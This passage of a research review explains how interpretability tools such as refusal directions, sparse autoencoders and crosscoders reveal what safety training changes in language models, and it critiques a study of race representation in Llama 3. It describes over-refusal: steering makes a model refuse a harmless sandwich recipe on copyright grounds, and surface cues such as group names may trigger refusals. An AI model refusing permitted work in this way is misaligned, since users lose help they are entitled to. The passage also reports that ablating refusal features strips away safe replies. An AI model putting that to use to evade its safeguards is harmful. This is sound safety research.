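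A further experiment separated the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal. Khindkar and Povarova asked Gemma ten questions about itself and added to its activations the difference of means between harmful and neutral prompts, which is the refusal direction under Arditi and colleagues' formula. Gemma still refused but gave different reasons. At the highest strength, the rate of words and phrases associated with dangerous content rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions left it at 2.16 or less. For example, Gemma had originally declined to reveal its safety guidelines by describing itself as an AI assistant. With the direction added, it declined on the grounds that the information might harm others.

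Part of that increase comes from the phrase "I cannot provide", which the word list counted as a sign of dangerous content, and the experiment used only ten prompts. Still, the direction seems to encode how to phrase a refusal as well as whether to refuse. A cue that raises the activation along it might therefore change only the phrasing, so researchers also need to check whether the cue changes the model's decision.

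### What the harm direction responds to

These studies give fairly good evidence that refusal depends at least partly on signals associated with harm, but they don't establish that those signals respond only to harm. If a group's name or an alarming word also raises the activation along the harm direction, that direction could cause the model to refuse based on the wording rather than on whether the request is harmful.

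Wording affects the measurements. Maruyama and Pace computed their harm directions from harmful prompts in seven categories, with ordinary instructions as the harmless contrast. The directions separated harmful from harmless test prompts very well even near the start of pretraining, when the model had learned almost nothing. Separation scores that early can only reflect words or other surface properties. After a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, the early scores for some categories fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, while scores after fine-tuning stayed high. The directions computed after fine-tuning therefore reflect more than vocabulary, but it is unclear how much vocabulary still contributes to them.

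Hateful requests are the harmful requests most likely to name a group. Maruyama and Pace found that the direction for discrimination was only moderately similar to the one for general harm, and the direction for hate speech was less similar still. During supervised fine-tuning, the hate speech direction became somewhat more similar to the general harm direction. Training may have taught the model that hate speech is harmful, or it may have made the model represent group names themselves as more like harm. We can't tell which from the directions alone, because the harmful prompts in these categories probably name groups far more often than the ordinary instructions do.

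Prompts that vary harm and group names independently could distinguish a readout change from a representation change. Zhao and colleagues' work suggests measuring the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, before and after safety training. If training makes a name raise only the refusal signal, a readout change is more likely. None of these studies ran that test.

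## Which sparse features differ between a model before and after training?

The directions in the previous section came from contrasts that researchers chose in advance, and each sparse autoencoder (SAE) described a single model. To find changes nobody thought to look for, researchers need to describe the model before and after training with the same set of features and see which ones differ. They call this model diffing, and its best-known tool is the crosscoder.

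### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. The researcher runs the same text through both models and records two activations for each token, x_base and x_chat, usually at the same layer. From the two together, the crosscoder computes how strongly each feature is active, zⱼ. Each feature has a single strength but two vectors, one for each model:

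x_base ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ^base and x_chat ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ^chat

If a nationality feature is active with a strength of 3, it adds 3 times its base vector to one reconstruction and 3 times its chat vector to the other. The two vectors can differ in length and direction. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the standard training loss as

‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ (‖dⱼ^base‖ + ‖dⱼ^chat‖)

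where x̂ is the reconstruction. This is the loss of an ordinary SAE with an error term for each model. The last term is called an L1 penalty.

The penalty adds the two lengths separately, which pushes features towards belonging to only one model. Suppose a feature's chat vector has length 1 and its base vector has length 0.05. Deleting the base vector reduces the sum of the lengths from 1.05 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, √(1² + 0.05²), deleting the base vector would reduce that length by only about 0.001, so the penalty would do little to push the base vector to zero.

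To sort the features, researchers compare the lengths of the two vectors with a relative norm score:

score = ½ [1 + (‖d^chat‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^chat‖, ‖d^base‖)]

If the chat vector has length 1.0 and the base vector has length 0.05, the score is ½ (1 + 0.95) = 0.975. A score near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, count a feature as chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, so its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. The feature in the example therefore looks like something training added.

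### Why a chat-only feature may not be new

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a concept look new when the base model already had it.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty sets a base vector to zero when it should be nonzero. For example, if a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, its score should be 0.875, just below the cutoff for chat-only. If a model contains the concept at strength a and the crosscoder reconstructs it at strength c, the loss is (a − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = a − λ/2, or at c = 0 if that value is negative. With λ = 0.5, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept at 0.75 in the chat model and at 0 in the base model, so the score is 1 and the concept is wrongly classified as chat-only.

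In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one concept into separate features for the two models. Suppose both models represent a concept with vectors of length 1, and it is active with strength 2. A single shared feature incurs a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) × λ = 4λ. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature together incur (2 × 1 + 2 × 1) × λ = 4λ and reconstruct the activations equally well. Splitting has an advantage when the two models use the concept on partly different text. An accurate description would then need three features (one for text where both models use it and one for each model alone), but two separate features can reconstruct the same activations with the same penalty and one fewer dictionary entry.

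Latent scaling tests for both errors. It takes the feature's chat vector and asks how much of it is present in the base model's activations, whatever the crosscoder's own base vector looks like. The answer is the value of β that minimises

Σᵢ ‖x_base,i − β zⱼ,ᵢ dⱼ^chat‖²

over many tokens i. Doing the same for the chat model gives a second scale, and the ratio of the two measures how specific the feature is to the chat model. If the fitted scales in the example are 0.6 for the base model and 0.8 for the chat model, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Despite its score of 0.975, the feature describes something that was largely there before training.

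A ratio of 0.75 is ambiguous. Minder and colleagues show that in the simple case where a feature is either on or off, β equals the strength of the concept multiplied by how often it is present when the feature is active. The base model might therefore represent the concept at three-quarters strength whenever the feature is active, or at full strength in three-quarters of those cases. A different concept that tends to occur alongside this one could also contribute to the ratio, so even a new feature may not have a ratio of zero.

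To tell the two errors apart, Minder and colleagues fit β separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and to the reconstruction error. The concept shows up in the reconstruction after latent decoupling, because other base features represent it, and in the reconstruction error after complete shrinkage, because no base feature does.

### How many features survive the test

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using activations from the 13th of its 26 layers and a mixture of web text and conversations. The dictionary had 73,728 features. With the standard penalty, 3,176 of them looked chat-only, but the ratio was above 0.6 for 2,132 of those.

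They then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text, here about 100 per token, and sets the others to zero. This rule doesn't penalise length, so nothing pushes a short base vector to zero. It also makes splitting a concept expensive because two features take up two of the 100 places. The same comparison on other pairs of models shows that the problem is general:

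| Models compared | Features that looked new, L1 | Share that were false, L1 | Features that looked new, BatchTopK | Share that were false, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
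| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma contained 301 features with latent-scaling ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 version, so the improvement doesn't come only from a stricter cutoff. The results for the two narrower fine-tunes in the last two rows are less encouraging, because BatchTopK avoided false discoveries there only by finding no features above the cutoff.

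A feature can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model writes. To measure the effect on output, Minder and colleagues fed base activations into the upper layers of the chat model. They compared the resulting word probabilities with the chat model's normal ones using KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. Then they replaced the crosscoder's description of the base activation with its description of the chat activation. Over 512 conversations, this reduced the divergence by 59% across whole replies and by 78% across the second to tenth tokens.

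BatchTopK made the norm score informative but didn't capture more of the difference between the models, since both crosscoders achieved almost the same reductions. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest norm scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Adding only the top half of these to the base activations reduced the early divergence by 50%, while adding only the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, though ranking the same features by latent scaling nearly closed the gap with BatchTopK.

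Both dictionaries miss much of the difference. Across whole replies, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it did reconstruct. Finding no suspicious feature is therefore weak evidence that training changed nothing suspicious. Crosscoders do better at the start of a reply, where the part they reconstructed was more than twice as effective as the part they missed. This helps in studying refusal, since a model's first few words usually show whether it will refuse.

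### Separate refusal features in Gemma

Several of the 134 chat-only features concern refusal. Minder and colleagues measured four of these on the same four short prompts. One feature, which they describe as detecting requests for harmful instructions, had an activation of 75.8 on a question about how to build a bomb and zero on the other three prompts. They describe another as detecting unethical content about race, gender and stereotypes. Its activation was 47.9 on "I really don't like french people!", 53.5 on a question about why men are so evil, and zero on the bomb question.

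The other two features are broader. The feature for sensitive content in general was active on all four prompts, including a question about whether sex should hurt, and the feature for harmful content was active on three.

A fifth feature responds to a refusal that has already appeared in the text, not to anything in the request. It was active after the model refused to say something offensive about Swiss people, and also when Minder and colleagues inserted a refusal after "Where is Paris?". The first example alone might have suggested that the feature detects insults, which is why researchers need to test more than typical examples.

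To test what the refusal features cause, Minder and colleagues added them to Gemma's activations while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?" With the feature for harmful instructions, Gemma refused to provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing equipment and safety, but then gave some general information. With the stereotype feature, it generated a warning that stereotypes are harmful before describing how to make cheese.

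The second result is weaker evidence about refusal. Minder and colleagues added the stereotype feature at five times the highest strength they observed on ordinary text, and even then Gemma mostly lectured the user and then answered. Ablating the feature and checking whether Gemma still refuses hateful requests would be a more direct test.

These results show that more than one harm feature affects whether Gemma refuses. The model encodes a request for dangerous instructions and a hostile remark about a nationality with different features, which can push its reply in different directions. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that harm directions vary by category.

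The feature could be responding to the hostility in "I really don't like french people!", to the nationality, or to both together, so these results don't show that Gemma is biased against requests that mention a group. To find out which, researchers would need to try prompts such as "I really like French people!", "Which cheeses do French people eat?" and "I really don't like loud people!". If the feature were active on the question about cheese, it might be a demographic shortcut. Researchers would then need to repeat the question with other nationalities and ablate the feature to see whether refusals changed.

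The features were also partly present in the base model. The four that Minder and colleagues compared have norm scores between 0.917 and 0.936, so their base vectors are 13% to 17% as long as their chat vectors. Latent scaling also found traces of all four in the base model, with reconstruction ratios between 0.15 and 0.25.

### Does training add concepts or reuse them?

Chat-only features could be concepts that training created, or concepts that the base model already had and the chat model uses in new situations. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish between the two.

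The difficulty arises because the crosscoder gives each feature only one strength for both models. Suppose the base model activates a refusal concept only when it reads a refusal, and the chat model also activates it when it reads a harmful request. On the harmful request, the concept is active only in the chat model. The crosscoder can't represent this with its shared refusal feature, so it needs a chat-only feature for a concept the base model already had.

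Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, one a base model and the other a version trained to be helpful. They found almost equal numbers of features exclusive to each. The interpretable exclusive features were active on similar text in both models, such as chatbot conversations. The crosscoder produced the same symmetrical pattern in a simulation where two models used the same concepts but did not always activate them together.

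The numbers of base-only and chat-only features aren't always similar. Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder had 1,437 base-only features, less than half the number of chat-only ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that the symmetry may depend on details of the models or the training setup.

A tied crosscoder tries to separate the two cases. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up by Minder and colleagues' team, describes it as a variant that lets the same feature have different strengths in the two models. Each concept has a shared strength and an extra strength for each model:

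x_base ≈ Σⱼ (zⱼ^shared + zⱼ^base) dⱼ^base and x_chat ≈ Σⱼ (zⱼ^shared + zⱼ^chat) dⱼ^chat

If the chat model uses a concept more widely than the base model does, only zⱼ^chat rises, and the crosscoder doesn't need a duplicate feature. In Gemma 2 2B, one tied feature was active on refusals in the chat model and on legal and medical disclaimers in the base model. Training may have built part of the chat model's refusal behaviour from these disclaimers.

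Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, make the most detailed case for reusing a base model's SAEs after training. They trained SAEs only on base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the corresponding chat models. Reconstruction was only 7% to 8% worse for chat activations on conversations than for base activations on ordinary text, and about five points of that came from the change in text rather than the change in model. So the base model's SAEs describe the chat model fairly well. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found something similar at all but the deepest layer it tested in a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked words.

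This might only mean that the activations barely changed. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of all tokens. The base SAE still explained much of the difference, but with different features. On average, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both, depending on the model and layer. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, a change in when existing features are active.

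Their test on refusal used Gemma 2 2B. For each feature of the base SAE, they measured how much more active it was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, separately in the base and chat models. Only five of the 64 features with the largest differences in the chat model were also among the top 64 in the base model. They then fitted a weighted sum of each set's vectors to the refusal direction:

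| Features chosen from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe replies to harmful requests after ablation | Refusals of harmless requests after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Before any ablation, nearly all the replies to harmful requests were safe. Ablating the direction built from the chat model's features reduced safety as much as ablating the refusal direction. Both sets of features were fitted the same way, so the fitting alone can't explain the difference. The base model's dictionary therefore already contained the vectors that the chat model uses for refusal, or at least useful approximations of them.

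However, a cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for only about 26% (0.51²) of the refusal direction's squared length. The remaining 74% could reflect other existing features, errors in the SAE or something that training added. An SAE trained only on the base model could not identify a new concept, while the L1 crosscoder makes existing concepts look new.

Differences in formatting may also partly explain the small overlap. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break after the instruction. Nakamura's measurements of activation shifts showed that a difference in template can look like an effect of training.

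*SafeEvo* (2026) provides further evidence of reuse. The base models it studied refused between 15% and 48% of harmful requests before any chat training. From each model, it extracted a small circuit containing less than 1% of the parameters. The circuits refused every harmful request when run alone, and ablating them eliminated refusal. A circuit that refused every request, harmful or not, would produce the same result, so this shows that a mechanism for refusal exists after pretraining but not what triggers it. The weak precursor of the refusal direction in OLMo 3's base model is consistent with this account, though most of that direction developed later.

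On balance, the evidence suggests that much of refusal reuses features the base model already had, though an unknown part remains unexplained. The most worrying shortcut might therefore involve no new feature. Suppose the base model already has a feature for nationalities, and safety training makes later layers use it to trigger refusal. At the layer where the feature appears, the crosscoder would correctly classify it as shared, because its vector and activations would be the same before and after training, but this would not reveal the change in how later layers use it. At a later layer, the change might appear as a refusal feature that is now also active on questions about nationalities.

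Researchers would therefore need to examine shared features and several layers, whereas Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only features in a single layer. Their BatchTopK crosscoder had 62,373 shared features, and about 39% of these had base and chat vectors with a cosine similarity below 0.9. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that shared features with dissimilar vectors are the same concepts used differently. Thousands of such changes could matter as much as the 134 features that looked new.

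### Looking only at the difference

A simpler method skips the shared dictionary and trains an SAE on the difference between the two activations:

Δ = x_chat − x_base

A difference SAE is trained on the difference between the two models' activations, so anything both models encode in the same way cancels and the dictionary represents only changes. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives equations for both the crosscoder and the difference SAE. For a small model, it lists an input of 1,920 numbers for the crosscoder and 960 for the difference SAE.

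Cancelling the content that both models share removes a known bias in crosscoders, which favor shared features over exclusive ones. Suppose one feature would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and another would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The shared feature reduces the total error more, by 1.2, so it gets the place in the dictionary even though the other explains more about what changed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that this competition also makes exclusive features harder to interpret, because a feature that helps only one model has to cover many unrelated situations to be included.

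To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared and penalised those less. The shared features absorbed much of what the models had in common. The exclusive features were then easier to interpret, and most related to using tools or behaving like a chatbot.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* found that, on Gemma 2 2B, the difference SAE recovered 88% of the gap in KL divergence, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. A much smaller difference SAE with 2,304 features still recovered 82%, so the result doesn't depend on a larger dictionary. The post concludes that crosscoders may not be the best default for comparing models. It also reports that features chosen from a base SAE, an approach close to that of Galichin and colleagues, were not interpretable in its experiments.

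The difference SAE is better at capturing what changed but no better at determining whether a concept is new. The difference is 0.7 times the concept's vector whether training strengthens an existing concept from 0.2 to 0.9 or creates a new one with a strength of 0.7. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to check whether the vector already carried information in the base model.

### Separating safety training from everything else

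A comparison of base and chat models shows the effects of all training after pretraining, not only safety fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues' list of interpretable chat-only features includes some for refusal, but also features for requests to summarise or rewrite text, jokes, the requested length of a reply and false statements by the user. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat template tokens. Some of these features may help with refusal, but many would probably appear in a chat model trained without safety examples.

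Refusal rates can change even when the training data has nothing to do with safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took two versions of a model that differed in the last stretch of pretraining and used reinforcement learning to train both to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points in one and 6.1 in the other. Latif and colleagues found a similar side effect in OLMo 3. A version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on mathematics gave unsafe answers to 39.2% of requests on AILuminate, another safety test, compared with 35.4% for the base model.

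Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages helps narrow down which stage caused a change. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found a working refusal direction in OLMo models by the end of supervised fine-tuning and a stronger effect after later stages. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained one crosscoder to compare a base model with a supervised version and another to compare it with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Most features were shared in both comparisons, but the distribution of model-specific features differed greatly between the two. Comparing only the base and final models would have blended these patterns.

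A crosscoder can also compare more than two models by learning one vector per model for each feature. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used this to follow features through many snapshots of a model during pretraining. For safety training, a researcher could compare a base model, a model trained to follow instructions without safety examples, and a model trained with them. If a feature's vectors had lengths 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in those three models, the feature would probably come from learning to follow instructions, while lengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 would suggest that it came from the safety examples.

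Developers rarely release a model that has been trained on ordinary instructions but not yet on safety examples. OLMo 3's supervised stage mixes the two, so the checkpoint after it reflects both kinds of training. A researcher could create the missing model by repeating the stage without the safety data. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly used controlled stages to teach models to refuse questions they couldn't answer and to refuse harmful requests. It did this because refusals in released models may reflect their training history. Teaching safety refusals first greatly reduced the models' general ability, while the reverse order preserved it. A feature that appears after the safety stage may therefore depend on what the model learned before that stage.

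Narrower comparisons give the crosscoder less to find. When the model was fine-tuned on medical text, Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder had no features above the cutoff, and adding a few thousand safety examples to training might have the same result. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a variant for such narrow fine-tunes.

Researchers also need to know how many differences would appear by chance. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, trained a "null" crosscoder on conditions with no systematic difference between them. It accepted a result only if the real crosscoder had at least twice as many condition-specific features as the null one. For a safety fine-tune, a suitable null might compare two models trained on the same data in different orders. If that comparison also produced a feature for hostile remarks about nationalities, researchers could not attribute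 the feature to the safety examples.

### Discovering differences without a hypothesis

These methods are attractive mainly because they might reveal a cue that nobody suspected. In the best recent example, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared models made by different companies: Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with a version of Qwen3 8B trained by DeepSeek.

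Jiralerspong and Bricken changed the crosscoder so that some features could describe only one model. In their main experiments, 5% of the dictionary was reserved for each model and the rest was shared. In simulations where they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model, this design found more of those concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false alarms. They consider that a good trade for a safety audit, because further tests can remove a false alarm but can't recover a missed feature.

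Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The model normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature made it produce propaganda, and subtracting the feature made it give a more truthful answer. The refusal evidently depended on a political topic. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and adding it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. The DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party feature.

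Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political features because of earlier research, but they did not expect the feature for copyright refusals in GPT-OSS. When they subtracted this feature, the model tried to produce copyrighted text it would normally refuse to reproduce, although it mostly made up the words. When they added the feature, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is close to what a search for shortcuts needs to find, because the feature represents a specific reason for refusing and the researchers found it without naming it first. However, the sandwich refusal came from steering, so it doesn't show that the feature causes over-refusal in ordinary use.

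To check that the features were exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map between each pair of models, used it to transfer each feature's vector to the other model, and steered that model with the transferred vector. A language model then rated how similar the effects were in the two models. All the main features received the highest possible score for exclusivity. This means that Llama has no directly corresponding direction that produces the same behaviour, though it may still contain information about the Communist Party's positions.

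Finding these features still depended on human choices. Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken used automatic descriptions to select potentially concerning ones, then tested those by steering. Such a filter might miss a feature labelled "nationalities", even if the feature made the model refuse harmless questions. The results also varied between training runs. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the narrower Chinese political features in only two or three.

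Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. Comparing models from different companies couldn't show this, because the models differ in pretraining data, architecture and every later stage of training. Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version would come closer to identifying the cause, but their method struggled with this in preliminary experiments. It produced "mirror features", which are near-duplicates of the same concept in the two models, similar to the symmetrical features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found.

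## How did alignment change the way Llama 3 represents race?

Few researchers have compared a model's internal representation of a demographic concept before and after training. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this for race in Llama 3 in *Aligned but Blind*. They compared base models with the Instruct versions, which they call aligned, and concluded that alignment made the models less likely to represent race when the wording is ambiguous. This would be a representation change, with roughly the opposite effect to over-refusal. The model would produce stereotypes because it did not represent "black" as the name of a group, so the word would not trigger its caution.

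### Explicit and implicit questions

Sun and colleagues adapted tests that psychologists use on people. In an implicit prompt, the model received two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and had to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. In an explicit prompt, it had to state how far it agreed that black is more related to the grenade and white to the walkman. The words covered three stereotypes, linking Black people with weapons, with guilt and with unpleasant things in general. The two kinds of prompt had similar length, word order and content, and each came in four variants, making 9,232 prompts in total.

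The score is the share of replies that associate the negative word with black. An unbiased model should score about 0% on explicit prompts, because it rejects the statements, and about 50% on implicit ones, because it has to assign the words somehow. In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment reduced explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.13% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%.

Two variations of the implicit prompts suggest why the aligned model scored so high on them. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", its score fell to 38.5%. When the prompt began with an instruction to consider black and white purely as colours, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as without the instruction. Sun and colleagues infer that the aligned model treats the ambiguous words as colours.

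This is plausible, but it changes what the 91.4% means. Many English phrases that don't refer to people link black with crime and disaster, and white with innocence. A model that pairs "black" with "guilty" after being told that black is a colour may be repeating that association. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging outputs, but it can't show that the model's racial associations became stronger.

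The base model may also just be bad at the task. Its 49.6% on explicit prompts is about what random answers would give. Suppose a model follows its association between black and negative words in a share c of the implicit prompts and guesses in the rest. Then

score = c + (1 − c) / 2

With c = 0.28 the score is 64%, and with c = 0.83 it is 91.5%. Alignment could therefore have produced the whole increase by teaching the model to do the exercise properly, without changing the association. Repeating the exercise with harmless pairs such as "coal" and "snow" would have tested this. If the base model put "black" after "coal" only 64% of the time, the rise would be weak evidence of a change in how the model represents race.

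### Race or colour inside the model

To find out how the models encode the two words, Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller 8-billion-parameter models. They gave the model a question asking whether "something" refers to race or color. They then replaced the activation of "something" at layer 2 with the activation of "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They repeated this with activations from every layer of the implicit prompt and averaged the changes to get a race-blind score:

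race-blind score = ΔP(colour) − ΔP(race)

If patching raises the probability of "color" from 0.40 to 0.55 and lowers that of "race" from 0.40 to 0.36, the score is 0.15 − (−0.04) = 0.19. A positive score means the activation reads more like a colour than a race, and a negative score means the opposite.

| Model and kind of prompt | "Black" and "white" | "Black" and "white", described as colours | Names |
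|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, implicit | 0.188 | 0.189 | −0.345 |
| Base, implicit | −0.022 | −0.022 | −0.038 |
| Aligned, explicit | 0.005 | 0.096 | −0.334 |
| Base, explicit | −0.051 | −0.030 | −0.042 |

In the aligned model, "black" and "white" in an implicit prompt score the same as when the prompt describes them as colours, while names score strongly as race. The scores for the implicit and colour prompts also rise and fall together across layers (r = 0.94). But both prompts use the same two words, so their activations were bound to be similar, whereas names have no colour meaning. A better comparison would have used the same words in a sentence plainly about race.

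The model may not clearly separate race from colour either. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recognise text about Black people, then looked up the vocabulary items most similar to the probe's direction. These were mostly versions of the word "black", along with the Chinese character for the colour. The probe may have partly learned to detect the word, since much of the text about Black people probably contains it.

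The base model's scores are a bigger problem. All six lie between −0.051 and −0.022, and Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents both meanings about equally. But its scores were also near zero where the right answer is obvious. Describing the words as colours left the implicit score at −0.022, and using names moved it only to −0.038. In the aligned model, switching to names moved the score by more than 0.5. Since the base model scores near zero even in the obvious cases, its near-zero scores can't show that it represents both meanings equally.

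The base model is probably just poor at answering a multiple-choice question about a patched word. Researchers could avoid this problem by using one model to read both sets of activations, for instance by patching the base model's activations into the aligned model. Galichin and colleagues found that a base model's sparse autoencoder describes the chat model fairly well, which suggests that the two models are similar enough to try this.

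Sun and colleagues also used SelfIE, a method in which a model describes one of its own activations in ordinary language. They sorted the descriptions with GPT-4o and then checked the labels by hand. The table gives the average number of descriptions related to race:

| Model | Implicit prompts | Explicit prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.4 | 129.6 |
| Aligned | 24.8 | 51.9 |

This is better evidence than the race-blind score, because the method clearly produces results on the base model. On implicit prompts, the aligned model gave about 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model. But it also gave 60% fewer on explicit prompts, where it is supposed to recognise race and behave well. Each model was describing its own activations, and alignment may train a model to avoid writing about race. Some of the drop could therefore reflect a change in what the model writes rather than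 in how it encodes race.

### Making the model treat the words as race

If the aligned model stereotypes because it doesn't represent race, adding race to its activations should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues recorded the activations of "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into implicit prompts. In the aligned 8B model, implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The link with weapons fell from 90% to 57.5%, with negative words from 100% to 75%, and with guilt from 100% to 82.5%.

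Sun and colleagues replaced the activations in ten consecutive layers at a time. Replacing them in early layers worked best, and replacing them after layer 18 had little or no effect. They conclude that the model has to represent race early on. Each of these measurements averages only 40 prompts, so one changed answer moves it by 2.5 percentage points.

The experiment also needed a control. Random answers would score 50%, so any change that disrupts the pairing task would lower a score of 97%. Activations from "Paint: black and white" might have had a similar effect. The pattern across layers doesn't rule this out, because by the later layers the model has probably copied what it needs from these words to later tokens, so replacing their activations there would do little, whatever the replacement contained.

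A second intervention changed the weights. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned 8B model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" are ambiguous in the question but refer to race in the answer. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, and applied it to different layers:

| Layers fine-tuned | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Bias on BBQ | Replies without a clear answer |
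|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| Early (1–20) | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Late (21–32) | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

Fine-tuning the early layers worked better on BBQ, a standard set of questions about social bias, and left the model better at answering questions. Its advantage on implicit bias is doubtful, because Sun and colleagues count 42.3% as a larger improvement than 58.7%, but their standard for an unbiased model is 50%, and the two results are almost equally far from it.

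Besides the racial meaning of "black" and "white", the training examples also taught an association between those words and discrimination. In one example, the question is whether white and black receive the same consideration at work, and the answer describes unequal enforcement and corporate bias. A model trained on hundreds of such answers learns to bring up discrimination whenever it encounters the two words, which could reduce stereotyping without activating any existing safeguard. Training on sentences that use the words racially but don't mention unfairness would distinguish between the two explanations.

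### Did the safeguards fail to activate?

Sun and colleagues explain their results by proposing that safeguards from alignment activate and suppress the stereotype when the model represents race, but stay inactive when ambiguous wording leaves race unrepresented. None of the experiments measured a safeguard. Sun and colleagues infer that the safeguards stay inactive, and the project page for *Aligned but Blind* says only that they "likely" fail to activate.

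Sun and colleagues also measured the behaviour and studied the mechanism largely in different models. The contrast between 8.13% explicit and 91.4% implicit bias comes from the 70B model, while the race-blind scores and interventions come from the 8B model. In the 8B model, explicit bias was 61.1% even after alignment, so whatever safeguard works in the 70B model hardly works in the one where they looked for its trigger. They could reply that the explicit prompts are ambiguous too, since most of the examples in them never mention people and their race-blind score is 0.005, about midway between race and colour, but then the low explicit bias in the 70B model needs another explanation.

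The names result is also hard to interpret. Each reply scores 1 if it is biased against Black people and 0 otherwise, so a refusal lowers the score just as a reversed pairing does. A score of 38.5% could mean that the model often refused, which would clearly point to a safeguard, or that it gave the negative words to white names more often than to Black ones, which would be less clear evidence of one.

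Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, counted refusals separately in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one task, the models completed a sentence about a person with a blank for the group, so the words for race were not ambiguous. They refused 13.6% of the sentences with a negative description and 3.4% of those with a positive one, which fits the idea of a safeguard that responds to a group combined with something negative. But when the models did answer, they almost always chose the stereotype, so naming the group plainly was not enough to prevent stereotyping.

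Kumar and colleagues argue that alignment hides bias on explicit tests but leaves it in place on implicit ones. Their figures only partly support this. On the most explicit task, choosing who should receive authority or resources, the models refused 16.1% of prompts but picked the stereotypical option in 98% of the rest. On sentence completion, an implicit task, the figure was 81.5%. So among the replies that gave an answer, the explicit task produced more stereotyping, the reverse of what Sun and colleagues found.

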